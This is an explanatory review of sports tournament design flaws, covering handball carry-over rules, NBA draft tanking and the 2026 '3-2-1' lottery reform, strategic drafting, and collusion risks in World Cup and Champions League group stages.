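Handball organisers also count only some of a team's matches, but they do it to save time. At the 2014 European men's championship, sixteen teams played in four groups of four, and the top three of each group advanced. The six teams advancing from each pair of groups then formed one "main round" group. Teams that had already met did not play again, and instead kept the result of their first match. Results against the eliminated team no longer counted, so a team could improve its main round score by influencing which of its opponents was eliminated.

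Poland had lost 20–19 to Serbia and 28–27 to France, and had to beat Russia to stay in. Russia had beaten Serbia 27–25, and Serbia still had to play France. If Serbia took at least a point from France, Russia would be out, and Poland would start the main round with no points. If Serbia lost, and Poland beat Russia by x goals, then Poland, Russia and Serbia would have one win each. Goal difference in the matches among the three would separate them:

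- Poland: x − 1
- Russia: 2 − x
- Serbia: −1

Poland would advance with any win over Russia. If it won by one or two goals, Russia would also advance, and Poland would carry forward its two points from the match. If it won by four or more, Serbia would advance instead of Russia, and Poland would carry forward only its defeat by Serbia. If it won by three, Russia and Serbia would be level, and Russia would advance if it had scored at least 19 goals against Poland.

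Poland led 23–18 in the 52nd minute and won 24–22. Later that evening France beat Serbia 31–28, so Poland went through with two points and Serbia was out. Csató is sure that the Polish coach and players knew they should not try for a bigger win. They may well have known, but a five-goal lead often shrinks in the last eight minutes of a handball match, and the score alone doesn't prove that they eased off. Playing the matches simultaneously would not have removed the incentive, because a narrow win was the best result for Poland whatever Serbia did.

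Slovenia had been in the same position two years earlier. It had to beat Iceland to advance, but if it won by more than three goals, it risked losing the points from that win. It won 34–32, and both teams advanced.

Csató proved that this problem exists whenever two teams from one group advance to the same group in the next stage and another team from their group does not. For example, suppose that in a group of three, a beats c 4–0, b beats a 1–0 and c beats b 2–0, and the top two advance. Team a finishes first on goal difference and b second, so a carries over its defeat to b. If a had beaten c only 2–0, a would still have finished first, but c would have been second, and a would have carried over its win over c.

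The European men's championship has used such a format since 2002. The women's championship, several world championships and, for some years, the women's Champions League have also used it. So have basketball, cricket and volleyball tournaments, for example the 2013 European basketball championship and the 2007 Cricket World Cup.

Two carry-over rules are safe from manipulation. Organisers can keep teams from the same group apart in the next stage, so that there are no results to carry over. Football's Champions League did this from 1999 to 2003, when it had two group stages. Alternatively, all the teams from a group can move on together with all their results. Neither rule suits handball, where the second stage is meant to eliminate teams without repeating matches.

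Csató therefore proposes that teams carry over the points from all their first-stage matches, including those against eliminated teams. Poland would then have taken two points into the main round whichever opponent advanced with it. But teams would start the main round further apart, and those at the bottom would find it hard to catch up. To narrow the gaps, he suggests carrying over only half the points, as the Belgian football league does before its championship play-off.

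He tested both versions on two formats of the men's world handball championship with 24 teams, with and without seeding, simulating a million tournaments for each design. Carrying over all the points made the results somewhat more predictable. With half the points, most of that effect disappeared, and seeding in the draw mattered less than under the existing rule. In both cases, the choice of format mattered more than the carry-over rule.

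When every match counts, a team also benefits from a weak first group. To see how much this matters, Csató simulated a tournament in which the organisers had wrongly ranked one of the two best teams 13th, so that it met a stronger opponent in its first group. This changed the teams' chances of winning very little.

The repair works only if organisers do not use the result between two teams from the same first group to break a tie in the main round. Otherwise, Poland would still want to advance with the team it had beaten. Even with that condition met, the repair prevents only some of the gains from manipulation. Just two of the six teams in a main-round group reached the semi-finals, so Poland could still have preferred to advance with the weaker of its two rivals.

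## Draft picks as a reward for losing

The flaws in qualification and carry-over rules were accidental, but leagues with a player draft deliberately reward losing. A team that chooses a player in the annual draft gets the exclusive right to sign that player. In a plain reverse-order draft, the team with the worst record chooses first, the second-worst chooses next, and so on.

The draft keeps rich clubs from outbidding everyone for the best newcomers, and letting the worst teams pick first should help them catch up. Fornwagner (2017) reports in *Incentives to lose revisited* that some studies found drafts made American football and baseball more balanced, while others found no effect. Clubs can trade players, so the best players may end up with the clubs that value them most, whichever club drafted them.

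For a single team, though, an early pick is very valuable, especially in basketball, where one player can improve a team's results for years. A team that can still reach the playoffs, the knockout stage that decides the title, has good reason to win. Once it can no longer qualify, a win gains it almost nothing and a loss may improve its pick.

### Do eliminated teams lose on purpose?

Eliminated teams are usually bad, and they may also be disheartened, so a run of defeats at the end of a season proves little. The National Basketball Association (NBA) gave economists a way around this by changing its draft rules twice within a few years. Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to win*, compared three seasons, allowing for the quality of both teams and for who played at home. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* gives their main results:

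| Season | How the NBA awarded the first pick | Eliminated teams compared with playoff-bound teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Worse records brought better picks | About 2.5 times as likely to lose |
| 1984–85 | Lottery with equal chances for the seven teams outside the playoffs | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Lottery among eleven teams, with better odds for worse records | More than twice as likely to lose |

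If teams lost more only because they were disheartened, they should have done so in 1984–85 too, so the middle row is the best evidence that the reward mattered. But it covers only one season, and a study that short can easily miss a modest effect. Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010), in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited*, used every NBA game from 1977 to 2007 and controlled for lasting differences between teams and between seasons. They also found more deliberate losing late in the season in the years when finishing last improved a team's draft prospects most.

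Fornwagner studied the National Hockey League (NHL) over 26 seasons between 1988 and 2016. Teams that missed the playoffs lost 58.57% of their games before elimination and 64.15% afterwards. These raw figures exaggerate the effect of elimination, because the worst teams are eliminated earliest and so play more of the games after elimination. With team strength, opponent and venue taken into account, elimination still significantly lowered a team's chance of winning in 17 of the 26 seasons, by 9 to 26 percentage points.

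To test whether low morale was the whole explanation, Fornwagner compared players' ice time before and after elimination. Fornwagner rated players by the average difference between goals scored and conceded while they were on the ice, using only games before elimination. In those games, a player one standard deviation better than average played about 21 seconds more per game than an average teammate. After elimination, the same player played about 3 seconds less. Low morale might make good players play badly, but it would not lead coaches to use them less.

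This is good evidence that the club chose to make these changes, but not necessarily in order to lose. A coach who wants to see what the young players can do would make the same changes, and the shift is small compared with the almost 17 minutes a typical player spends on the ice. The effect also did not shrink steadily as the NHL reduced the reward for finishing last. It was largest in 2015, just after the league cut the last-placed team's chance in the lottery from 25% to 20%, probably because Connor McDavid, the most coveted prospect in years, was entering that draft. In Australian football, a 2009 study by Borland and colleagues found no drop in effort and suggested that the benefit of a low finish there was too small to make clubs try less.

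NBA commissioner Adam Silver said in March 2026 that it had become almost impossible to tell tanking from genuine rebuilding (ASAP Sports, *NBA Media Conference*, 2026). The Ringer (2025) lists the usual methods: odd line-ups, sudden injuries to key players and a late shift to developing young players. The league can't dictate who plays, so it has to change what teams gain by losing.

### Lotteries

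When every team outside the playoffs has the same odds in the draft lottery, as in 1985, an eliminated team can't improve its chances by losing. But the best of these teams is then as likely to get the first pick as the worst, so the draft does less to balance the league. A team on the edge of the playoffs still has a reason to lose, because it gives up its lottery chance if it gets in.

Weighted odds help the worst teams more, but they also bring back the incentive to lose. Between 2019 and 2026 the NBA gave the three worst teams a 14% chance each of the first pick and the fourth-worst 12.5%. The league hoped that equal odds for the bottom three would stop teams from trying to finish last. But the lottery decided only the first four picks, and the remaining teams chose in reverse order of their records. The worst team could therefore fall no lower than fifth and the second-worst no lower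 than sixth, so losing still had some value even among the bottom three.

### Counting only part of the season

Several economists would keep the reverse order but settle it before the season ends. Liam Lenten proposed ranking teams in the order in which they are mathematically eliminated from the playoff race, so that the first team out picks first. A team would then gain nothing by losing after its elimination, but a team with almost no hope of the playoffs would still gain by losing before it, because the sooner it is out, the better its pick. Kazachkov and Vardi make this objection in *On Tanking and Competitive Balance* (2020) and add that supporters could not easily check the order, because working out whether a team is eliminated can be computationally hard.

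The "Gold Plan", named after Adam Gold, ranks teams by their wins after elimination from the playoffs, and the team with the most wins picks first. Weak teams are usually eliminated earlier, so they have more games in which to collect wins. A team that wins 25% of its games and is eliminated with 20 left can expect five wins, compared with 3.6 for a team that wins 45% and is eliminated with eight left. But a team that wins only 15% can expect just three wins from 20 games, so the plan may give the least help to the team that needs it most. theScore's *The NBA is flailing in its own tank* notes that teams might also lose early in the season to be eliminated sooner, then start trying.

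The Professional Women's Hockey League has used the Gold Plan since its first season, in 2024. New York finished last that year and still earned the first pick. The season was a limited test of the plan, because only two of the six teams missed the playoffs.

Some related proposals switch the rule on a particular date instead of when a team is eliminated. Losses improve a team's draft position before the date and wins improve it afterwards, so a team can plan to lose first and win later. Benesh would keep the date uncertain to prevent this, which makes the incentive to lose less clear but doesn't remove it. If a loss before the switch is worth as much as a win after it, a team still improves its expected draft position by losing as long as it thinks the switch has probably not happened yet.

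Kazachkov and Vardi propose a simpler rule. The league announces a fixed breakpoint in the season, and the teams that miss the playoffs pick in reverse order of their standing at the breakpoint rather than at the end of the season. In their model, the playoffs are worth far more to a team than any draft pick, so teams that can still make the playoffs always try to win. Eliminated teams in the model lose on purpose until the breakpoint but almost never after it.

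The exception resembles Csató's seeding paradox. Suppose three of six teams reach the playoffs, and W, X, Y and Z stood third to sixth, in that order, at the breakpoint. X and Z can no longer qualify, W and Y are competing for the last playoff place, and X plays Y. If X wins, W gets the place and the other three pick in the order Z, Y, X. If X loses, Y gets the place and the order is Z, X, W, so losing moves X up from third pick to second.

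Such cases arise only against a particular opponent at a particular moment, and Kazachkov and Vardi's simulations suggest that the rule would remove most tanking. In the simulations, some teams always play to win and the others lose whenever losing helps them. With the breakpoint after about 68 to 72 of the NBA's 82 games, teams threw 57–72% fewer games than when the final standings set the draft order.

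An earlier breakpoint leaves fewer games from which to judge the teams, but tanking distorts the later games anyway. In simulations, the draft order was closer to the teams' true order than under Lenten's rule or the NBA lottery of the time, however many teams were willing to tank. It was also closer than the final table when between about a quarter and three-quarters of teams were willing to tank. The assumption about the playoffs is the weak point, because a team may start losing on purpose while it could still qualify if it believes, as Silver said in March that many followers of the league do, that the middle of the table is the worst place to be.

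### Odds that change during or across seasons

Banchio and Munro's lottery adjusts the odds after every game so that full effort is always in a team's interest. The extra odds from a loss must never be worth more to a team than the playoff chances it gives up by losing, so a loss can improve its odds only while it is still in the playoff race. Unlike a single breakpoint, this method uses as much of each team's season as it can without giving the team a reason to lose. It depends on the league knowing how much each team values the playoffs and drafting the next star, and Kazachkov and Vardi note that it would be harder to explain to fans.

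A league can also base the odds on more than one season. The WNBA, the women's league, bases its lottery on the worst records over two seasons. In March 2026 the NBA considered a version that would count a team with fewer than 25 wins in a season as having 25 (Associated Press' *NBA shares some anti-tanking concepts with owners, AP sources say*). A team sure to finish below 25 would then have no reason to lose. A team on course for 32 wins would still gain by losing more games, down to 25 wins, and those losses would help it in two lotteries instead of one.

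### What the NBA decided in 2026

The NBA kept its old odds for the 2025 lottery and began consulting on a reform that October. Tanking in the season that followed was the worst yet. Five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February. The league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for holding two of its best players out of the fourth quarter in two games, one of which Utah won. Utah had traded away its next first-round pick but would keep it if it fell in the top eight, so the team could have lost the pick by winning too often. All four teams that moved up in the May lottery had worked to improve their draft position late in the season, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Adam Silver says NBA to present '3-2-1' anti-tanking proposal*.

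A lottery reform needs three-quarters of the 30 teams, and one had failed in 2014 with 17 votes. On 28 May 2026 the owners approved the "3-2-1 Lottery" by 29 votes to 1, as WCCB Charlotte's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) reported. It covers the drafts of 2027 to 2029. The lottery now decides the first 16 picks, and the number of balls depends on where a team finishes:

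| Finish | Teams | Balls each | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the matches between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

The last two rows concern the play-in, a short tournament in which the teams placed seventh to tenth in each of the league's two conferences compete for the last playoff places.

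Teams that finish in the bottom three will now choose, on average, about one place later than the seven teams just above them, even though the league guarantees them at least the 12th pick. Two bad teams that meet in April with a place outside the bottom three at stake should therefore both want to win. An extra loss doesn't change the lottery odds of a team that stays among the seven with three balls.

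The incentive to lose has shifted to teams higher in the standings. A team that finishes tenth in its conference gets two lottery balls, while one that just misses the play-in gets three. Dropping out of the play-in raises a tenth-placed team's chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1% and improves its average pick by more than one place, but the team gives up its chance at the playoffs. To get there from tenth, it must win two games in a row, which has a 16% probability if its chance in each is 40%. Most teams would probably prefer the playoff chance, but an owner who expects a quick playoff defeat and likes the next draft class might not. Teams that finish ninth or tenth keep their balls even if they reach the playoffs, so they have no reason to lose in the play-in.

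The NBA's 2026 lottery reform also bars a team from winning the first pick two years running or a top-five pick three years running. Hoops Rumors' *NBA’s Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) reports that the second limit counts the 2025 and 2026 drafts and still applies to a pick after it is traded. Utah's 2027 pick therefore can't land in the top five. Memphis, which cast the only vote against the plan, has a claim on that pick. These limits make long-term tanking less attractive, but they equally hurt a team that is bad for three years without trying to lose.

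The league can now also punish teams by taking away lottery balls or changing the draft order, and fines could reach $10 million, according to theScore. Punishment is a useful backstop for blatant cases like Utah's, but as Silver said in March, tanking is hard to tell from rebuilding. The first season under the new lottery began in autumn 2026, so evidence about how teams respond will take time. Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, give the reform as an example of a rule change that raises new research questions.

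### Choosing players strategically

A draft can also go wrong after the league sets the order. In 1979 Steven Brams and Philip Straffin asked what happens if every team knows how the others rank the players and plans its picks accordingly. *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports* (Austin, 2015) describes their example, in which teams A, B and C choose six players over two rounds, picking in that order each round.

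| Team | Ranking of the players, best first | Players if all pick honestly | Players if all pick strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 5, 6, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 2 |
| C | 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2 | 3 and 4 | 6 and 4 |

A team that picks honestly always takes the best player left. C can do better by taking player 6 in the first round. Player 3 will still be there in the second round, because A prefers player 2 and B ranks 3 last. C then gets its two favourites and leaves B with 5 and 4.

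B can anticipate this and take player 2 first, since nobody else is in a hurry to take player 5. C's best choice is then player 3. A, having used its first pick on player 1, must settle for player 4 in the second round, so B's precaution leaves A worse off.

A can see that coming too, so it does best to open with player 3, knowing that player 1 will still be available at its next pick. B takes 5 or 2, C takes 6, A takes 1, B takes the other of 5 and 2, and C gets 4. Every team has done the best it could given how the others would respond, but each has one player it likes less than under honest picking. If A alone goes back to opening with player 1, it gets 1 and 4, which is worse still. Brams and Straffin compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects who each do what is best for themselves both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet.

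With two teams, strategic picking may help one at the other's expense, but it never leaves both worse off. In the three-team example, a three-way trade afterwards would repair the damage, giving A player 2, B player 6 and C player 3.

A different order would do the same. If B picks first, C second and A third, strategic picking leads to the same result as honest picking, and A gets players 1 and 2. A is better off with the third pick than with the first, so a team in its position would hurt itself by losing games to move up. This result depends on the teams knowing one another's rankings, which real clubs try hard to hide. Lecture slides from TU Delft's *Applications to Athletics* (2010) quote a newspaper report of American football teams feigning interest in players they have no intention of choosing.

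## Final group matches in which one result suits both teams

A team that loses on purpose to get a better draft pick usually faces an opponent that wants to win. In the last round of a group stage, both teams may want the same result, so neither has a reason to prevent it.

The best-known case is the World Cup match between West Germany and Austria in Gijón on 25 June 1982. Algeria and Chile, the other teams in the group, had played their last match the day before. A win was worth two points, the top two teams advanced, and goal difference separated teams level on points.

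| Team | Matches played | Points | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | 3–0 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 5–5 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | 5–3 |

West Germany had to beat Austria to advance. If it won by one or two goals, all three teams would have four points and Algeria would go out with the worst goal difference. If it won by three, Austria would probably go out instead. West Germany scored after about ten minutes, and both teams then seemingly quit playing (Skretta, 2026, *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*). Algeria protested to FIFA without success. People still call the match the "Disgrace of Gijón".

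Since then, the last two matches in each World Cup group have kicked off at the same time. If this had been the rule in 1982, Austria would not have known how heavily it could lose and still advance, because that depended on the score in Algeria's match against Chile.

Simultaneous kick-offs don't prevent collusion when the first two rounds have already ensured that a draw would send both teams through. Before the last round of their group at the 2014 World Cup, Germany and the United States had four points each and were about to play each other, while Portugal and Ghana had one each. A draw would have taken both leaders to five points, which neither of the others could reach, so they could have agreed on it days earlier, whatever happened in the other match. Germany won 1–0, and both teams advanced anyway.

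In 2018 Denmark needed a point against France, which had already qualified and needed a point to be sure of first place. The match ended 0–0. The Danish coach said afterwards that it would have been "stupid to open up a lot of space" against France's counterattacks. Outsiders can rarely prove collusion because teams can have good tactical reasons like this one for playing cautiously.

### Four kinds of match

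To find out how often such situations arise, researchers sort matches by what the two teams still have at stake. Devriesere, Goossens and Spieksma (2025), in *Beyond Round Robin*, use four classes:

- Stakeless: the result can no longer change either team's prize.
- Asymmetric: the result can no longer change the prize of exactly one team.
- Collusive: both teams still have something at stake, but some result guarantees each of them the best prize it can still get.
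- Competitive: both teams have something at stake, and no result satisfies both.

A match's class depends only on the standings and the remaining fixtures, so a match can be classed as collusive even if both teams try to win it. In a World Cup group, researchers usually define the prize as a place in the knockout stage, which leaves out any preference for a particular opponent.

Asymmetric matches are a problem for the other teams in the group, because the indifferent team may field its reserves. Csató and Gyimesi (2025), in *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups*, argue that the damage depends on how strong the indifferent team is. In 2022 France had already qualified when it made nine changes and lost to Tunisia, although the Elo ratings gave it an expected score of 0.88. Canada had already gone out when it played Morocco, but its expected score was only 0.34, so its lack of incentive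 was less likely to change the result. A qualified team, unlike an eliminated one, also has a reason to rest players for the next round.

In a group of four in which the top two advance, there are 15 possible combinations of points and fixtures before the last round. Only one produces a collusive match: two teams with four points each play each other, while the other two teams have one point each. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* reports simulations of the World Cups from 2010 to 2022, in which about 58.5% of last-round matches were competitive, 26.8% asymmetric, 13.6% stakeless and 1.1% collusive. With 16 last-round matches per tournament, a World Cup in that format would have a collusive match about once every five or six editions.

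### The gain from scoring and the loss from conceding

The four classes do not distinguish a remote chance of elimination from a serious one. Before England played Wales in 2022, England could be eliminated only by losing, and even then the probability was less than 2%. The match still counted as competitive under the strict definition.

Csató and his colleague András Gyimesi therefore proposed a model that uses probabilities, in *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports*. Every match starts at 0–0, so they compare a goalless draw with a win and with a defeat. For team i,

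G_i = P_i(win) − P_i(0–0) and L_i = P_i(0–0) − P_i(defeat),

where P_i is the team's probability of qualifying after that result. G is what the team gains if attacking succeeds, and L is what it loses if attacking fails and it concedes. To estimate the probabilities, the program simulates all the other unfinished matches 1,000 times. It also draws the winning margin at random, so that strong teams tend to win by more goals.

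A team counts as indifferent if neither G nor L exceeds two percentage points. Any other team defends if L is larger than G and attacks otherwise. This gives six types of match. The last column shows how common each was in the simulated World Cups from 2010 to 2022.

| Type | One team | The other team | Share of last-round matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | Attacks | Defends | 44.2% |
| Offensive asymmetric | Attacks | Indifferent | 17.4% |
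| Unimportant | Indifferent | Indifferent | 16.8% |
| Defensive asymmetric | Defends | Indifferent | 13.7% |
| Offensive | Attacks | Attacks | 4.9% |
| Defensive | Defends | Defends | 3.1% |

Argentina's match against Poland in 2022 is a good example of a defensive match. Before it, Poland had four points and a goal difference of +2, Argentina had three points and +1, Saudi Arabia three and −1, and Mexico one and −2. Saudi Arabia and Mexico played each other at the same time.

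| | Qualifies after a win | After 0–0 | After a defeat | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 100% | 71.7% | 0% | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Poland | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 0 | 68.8 |

A draw was enough for Poland, but Argentina would have finished third with a draw if Saudi Arabia had won or Mexico had won by a very large margin. No result guaranteed both teams a place, so the match was competitive rather than collusive by the strict definition, although each team had far more to lose by conceding than to gain by scoring.

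The model also measures the strength of this incentive for each team as the difference between L and G, which is 43.3 points for Argentina and 68.8 for Poland. The value for the match is the smaller of the two, 43.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, on the assumption that the team with the weaker incentive decides how the match goes.

Saudi Arabia against Mexico was also competitive by the strict definition, but both teams had to attack. Mexico could not qualify with a draw, and a goalless draw would have been enough for Saudi Arabia only about a quarter of the time.

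Argentina won 2–0 instead of settling for the draw, and Poland advanced only because its goal difference was one better than Mexico's. This does not refute the model, which describes what teams stand to gain at kick-off and does not predict scores. Still, teams can want to play safely and fail, or simply want to win.

The model does not account for how incentives change with every goal, in this match or elsewhere, and it assumes that each team ignores the possibility that others are also adjusting their tactics. The 2% threshold for treating a team as indifferent is also a choice. Whether a team with a 1% risk counts as indifferent matters little in a World Cup group, but it matters more in a large league table, where many teams still have a small chance of moving up or down.

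There is some evidence that teams respond to these incentives. According to the same paper, Medina (2026) found that teams in past World Cups and European Championships drew significantly more often when a draw suited both, and that betting odds already reflected this. Teams with similar records after two rounds also tend to be evenly matched, which may explain part of the pattern.

### Groups of three

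In January 2017 FIFA decided to expand the 2026 World Cup to 48 teams, in 16 groups of three with two teams advancing from each. This would have brought back the problem of 1982 in every group, because three teams cannot play two matches at once. In *Fixing Match-Fixing*, Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2018) call the team that sits out the last match "passive", because it has to wait while the other two determine whether it advances.

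Suppose A beats B 1–0 and then loses 1–0 to C. The last match is B against C. A win earns three points, and goal difference, then goals scored, breaks ties on points.

| Result of B against C | Teams that advance |
|---|---|
| C wins, or a draw | C and A |
| B wins 1–0 | All three are level, and further tie-breaks decide |
| B wins 2–1, 3–2 and so on | B and C |
| B wins by two or more | B and A |

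If B leads 2–1, neither team needs another goal. All three teams would finish with three points and a goal difference of zero, but A would have scored one goal and the others two each.

Guyon studied this format in 2020 and found that the risk is lowest if the strongest team plays in the group's first two matches. It will probably win both and take one of the two places, leaving the other teams to compete for the second. But then none of the 16 favourites would play on the last matchday of the group stage, and the probability of a collusive match in at least one group would still be unacceptably high. Banning draws does not solve the problem, because a win can also suit both teams, as in the example. Nor does a system that awards three points for a win, two for winning a penalty shoot-out, one for losing it and none for a defeat.

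Chater and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulating several formats for 32, 40 and 48 teams, each with every possible order of matches. For the World Cup's groups of four, they found the fewest competitive matches when the two strongest teams met in the last round, presumably because both had often qualified by then. Their figures for 48 teams are less reliable because, as Csató and Gyimesi point out, the model was fitted to World Cups with 32 teams and covers only the last group to play, in which the teams know exactly what they need.

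Two changes could have greatly reduced the risk of collusion in the groups of three, according to simulations by Stronka (2024). One is to break ties on points partly at random. In the example, if C lost narrowly and all three teams finished level on points, an even lottery would give C only a two-thirds chance of advancing, so it would rather avoid losing. The other is dynamic scheduling, in which earlier results determine which match comes next. In the simulations, the two changes together reduced the expected number of matches with a high risk of collusion from 5.5 per tournament, or about one for every three groups, to 0.26, or about one every four tournaments.

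That is a large reduction, but random tie-breaking would sometimes eliminate a team that goal difference would have saved. Organisers would have to explain this to the team's supporters, who would have seen no sign of collusion. FIFA chose a simpler solution in March 2023, when it replaced the 16 groups of three with 12 groups of four, saying that this "mitigates the risk of collusion".

### What changed at the 2026 World Cup

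Guajardo and Krumer pointed out in *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups* that the new format did not remove the risk. The eight best of the twelve third-placed teams now advanced, and four points are usually enough to be among them. Two teams with three points each could therefore often both advance by drawing.

For the 2026 World Cup, FIFA increased the number of teams from 32 to 48, allowed third-placed teams to qualify, and ranked tied teams by the results between them before goal difference. The November 2026 version of *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* adds these changes one at a time to separate their effects. Its simulations use the real groups and the teams' Elo ratings.

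Expanding from 32 to 48 teams changed about one in eight last-round matches from antagonistic to unimportant. The added teams are weaker, so groups are more lopsided. The probability that two teams in a group both win their first two matches and then play each other with nothing left to decide rose from 7.8% to 20%.

Letting third-placed teams qualify reduced the share of antagonistic matches by more than 15 percentage points, and most of those matches became offensive instead. For example, two teams that have each lost their first two matches are no longer out, because the winner of their match may still finish as one of the best third-placed teams. The share of defensive matches also rose, but by much less.

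The new tie-break made the problem worse because a team that has beaten its closest rival can no longer fall behind it on goal difference, so more places are settled before the last round. This raised the share of unimportant matches by about 5.6 percentage points, mostly by reducing the share of matches in which one team had a reason to attack.

Together, the reforms doubled the share of unimportant matches, from less than 20% to almost 40%. The share of antagonistic matches fell from at least 40% to less than 20%, and the share of offensive matches at least tripled. Defensive matches were the rarest type, at about 4.7%, but a tournament with 24 last-round matches would still have at least one about 70% of the time.

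Medina also simulated the tournament and found that uncompetitive final matches nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026. He attributed this mainly to the head-to-head tie-break and the third-place rule. In Csató and Gyimesi's simulations, much of the increase comes from the expansion instead, and on balance they consider the third-place rule an improvement because it produces more matches that both teams need to win. The two studies define an uncompetitive match differently, and the measured effect of each change may also depend on the order in which a program adds them. Both studies found that the head-to-head rule did harm, and it is the easiest of the three changes to reverse.

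France and Norway met in the last round of group matches after both had qualified. Norway made ten changes to its lineup and left its main goalscorer, Erling Haaland, on the bench. Its coach said he "could not care too much about that game now".

### The advantage of playing last

The twelve groups finished over four days, from 24 to 27 June, so teams in the last groups knew how many points and goals a third-placed team would need to advance, while teams in the early groups had to guess. Nee (2026), in *Scotland is a victim of a hidden unfair advantage*, complained that the expansion had compromised the competition at the most basic level, and cited Scotland, South Korea and Senegal. Braga (2026), in *Novo formato da Copa do Mundo cria distorções*, made a similar complaint in Brazil about an advantage in the final round.

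Simulations suggest that the advantage is considerable. Medina found that teams in groups that finish later are more tempted to play for whatever result sends them through. The same information also leaves strong teams with less to play for. In simulations based on October 2024 ratings, Csató and Gyimesi estimated that Argentina would already have qualified before its last match with a probability of 64% if nobody knew whether third place would be enough, and 92% if a guaranteed third place always counted as enough. The true probability lies between the two and is higher for groups that play late.

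The last group match of the 2026 World Cup was Algeria against Austria in Kansas City on the night of 27 June. A draw would send both teams through. Iran had finished its group matches the night before and needed either team to win to be one of the eight best third-placed teams. AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026) described the draw as a "win-win result".

Near the end the score was 2–2, and Algeria seemed content to run down the clock. According to Pardon (2026), in *malgré un scénario dingue, Algérie*, the match had turned into a caricature after the second-half cooling break. With about a minute of stoppage time left, Riyad Mahrez scored for Algeria and put Austria on the verge of elimination. Moments later Saša Kalajdžić equalised for Austria, which eliminated Iran.

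The long quiet spell is what one would expect from the incentives, but the ending does not fit an agreement. If there was one, Algeria broke it at the worst possible moment for Austria. It is not clear that Mahrez's goal was in Algeria's interest, because the group's runner-up had to play Spain, the European champion, while Algeria, by finishing third, got a potentially easier match against Switzerland. Tacit collusion is fragile because each team has to trust that nobody on the other side will take a good chance. Forty-four years earlier Algeria had been in Iran's position, needing a result that two other teams had no incentive to produce.

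Playing all 24 last-round matches at the same time would remove the advantage, but broadcasters would lose most of their audience. Other proposals change the format:

- Csató and Gyimesi would put the stronger teams in eight groups and the weaker ones in four. The winners of the strong groups would go straight to the last 16. Their runners-up would play off against the top two from each weak group.
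- Medina would let only the top two in each group advance and give the best group winners a place in the last 16 without playing the first knockout round.
- Guajardo and Krumer proposed, among other formats, a group stage of only two rounds, in which the results of the first decide who plays whom in the second.

In Csató and Gyimesi's simulations, their format reduced the probability that a strong team had nothing to play for in its last match to 2.5% or less. Under the official format, the probability for the sixteenth-strongest team was between 39% and 66%. Their format would also need 96 matches instead of 104. They checked whether the unbalanced groups might let a team benefit from being placed in a weaker pot, and found no sign of it. However, weaker teams would have a harder route to the last 16 and fewer chances to play the best teams.

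Medina's format ends the comparison of third-placed teams. But only eight of the twelve group winners would get a bye, so a team whose group finished late would still know exactly how many goals it needed to get one.

### The Champions League since 2024

In 2024/25, UEFA replaced the Champions League's eight groups of four with a single table of 36 clubs. The top eight go straight to the last 16, the next 16 enter a play-off round, and the other 12 are eliminated. UEFA promised that the change would give every club more competitive matches.

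Devriesere and colleagues tested the claim by simulating both formats, with 10,000 seasons for each of 12 possible group schedules and each of five single-table schedules. It is hard to work out whether a club in a table of 36 is already sure of its prize, because that depends on every remaining match, so they used integer programming to search the possible results for one that would still change the club's prize. The figures below are averages over the schedules.

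| Share of all matches | Groups of four | Single table |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeless | 2.60% | 0.75% |
| Asymmetric | 10.71% | 5.27% |
| Collusive | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| All three | 13.43% | 6.05% |

Most of these matches fall in the last round. In the group format, 58% of last-round matches were uncompetitive under the best schedule and 59% under the worst, compared with 35% and 42% in the single table. The club with nothing left to play for was often a group leader that had secured its place early, but in the single table it is more often a club near the bottom that is already eliminated.

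The order of the matches makes some difference. The single table had the fewest uncompetitive matches when clubs of similar strength met early and the most when they met at the end, although many people would expect the reverse. Devriesere and colleagues suggest that evenly matched clubs often draw, so playing those matches early keeps the clubs close in points until the decisive rounds.

It is less clear whether the new format also reduces collusion. At least one collusive match occurred in about 8% to 14% of simulated seasons with groups, depending on the schedule, and in 5% to 13% of those with a single table. However, *Encouraging offensive play* (Csató and Winkelmann, 2026) summarises the later journal version of the study as finding more collusive matches in the new format. Strictly collusive matches are very rare in both formats, and the ranges overlap so much that the difference hardly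 matters.

The probabilistic model's results are more worrying because it also counts matches in which a draw is very likely, though not certain, to suit both clubs. Defensive matches made up about 2% of last-round matches in a balanced group and 6% to 8% in the single table. Matches with strong incentives to draw were almost unknown in the groups but made up 2% of last-round matches in the new Champions League.

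Such a match took place on 19 December 2024 in the Conference League, UEFA's third-tier competition, which has the same format but with six rounds instead of eight. Borac Banja Luka and Omonia were 20th and 21st before the match, and the top 24 advanced. A goalless draw would guarantee Borac a place and give Omonia a 98% chance of one. A one-goal defeat would leave Borac with a 50% chance or Omonia with a 29% chance. The match ended 0–0 and both clubs advanced. The match was not collusive by the strict definition, because Omonia could still have been eliminated after a draw, but that risk was too small to make either club attack.

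The new format also has many more matches in which both clubs should attack, up from less than 4.5% of the last round to more than 17%. A draw more often leaves a club just outside the places it wants, in ninth or 25th, than it does in a group of four.

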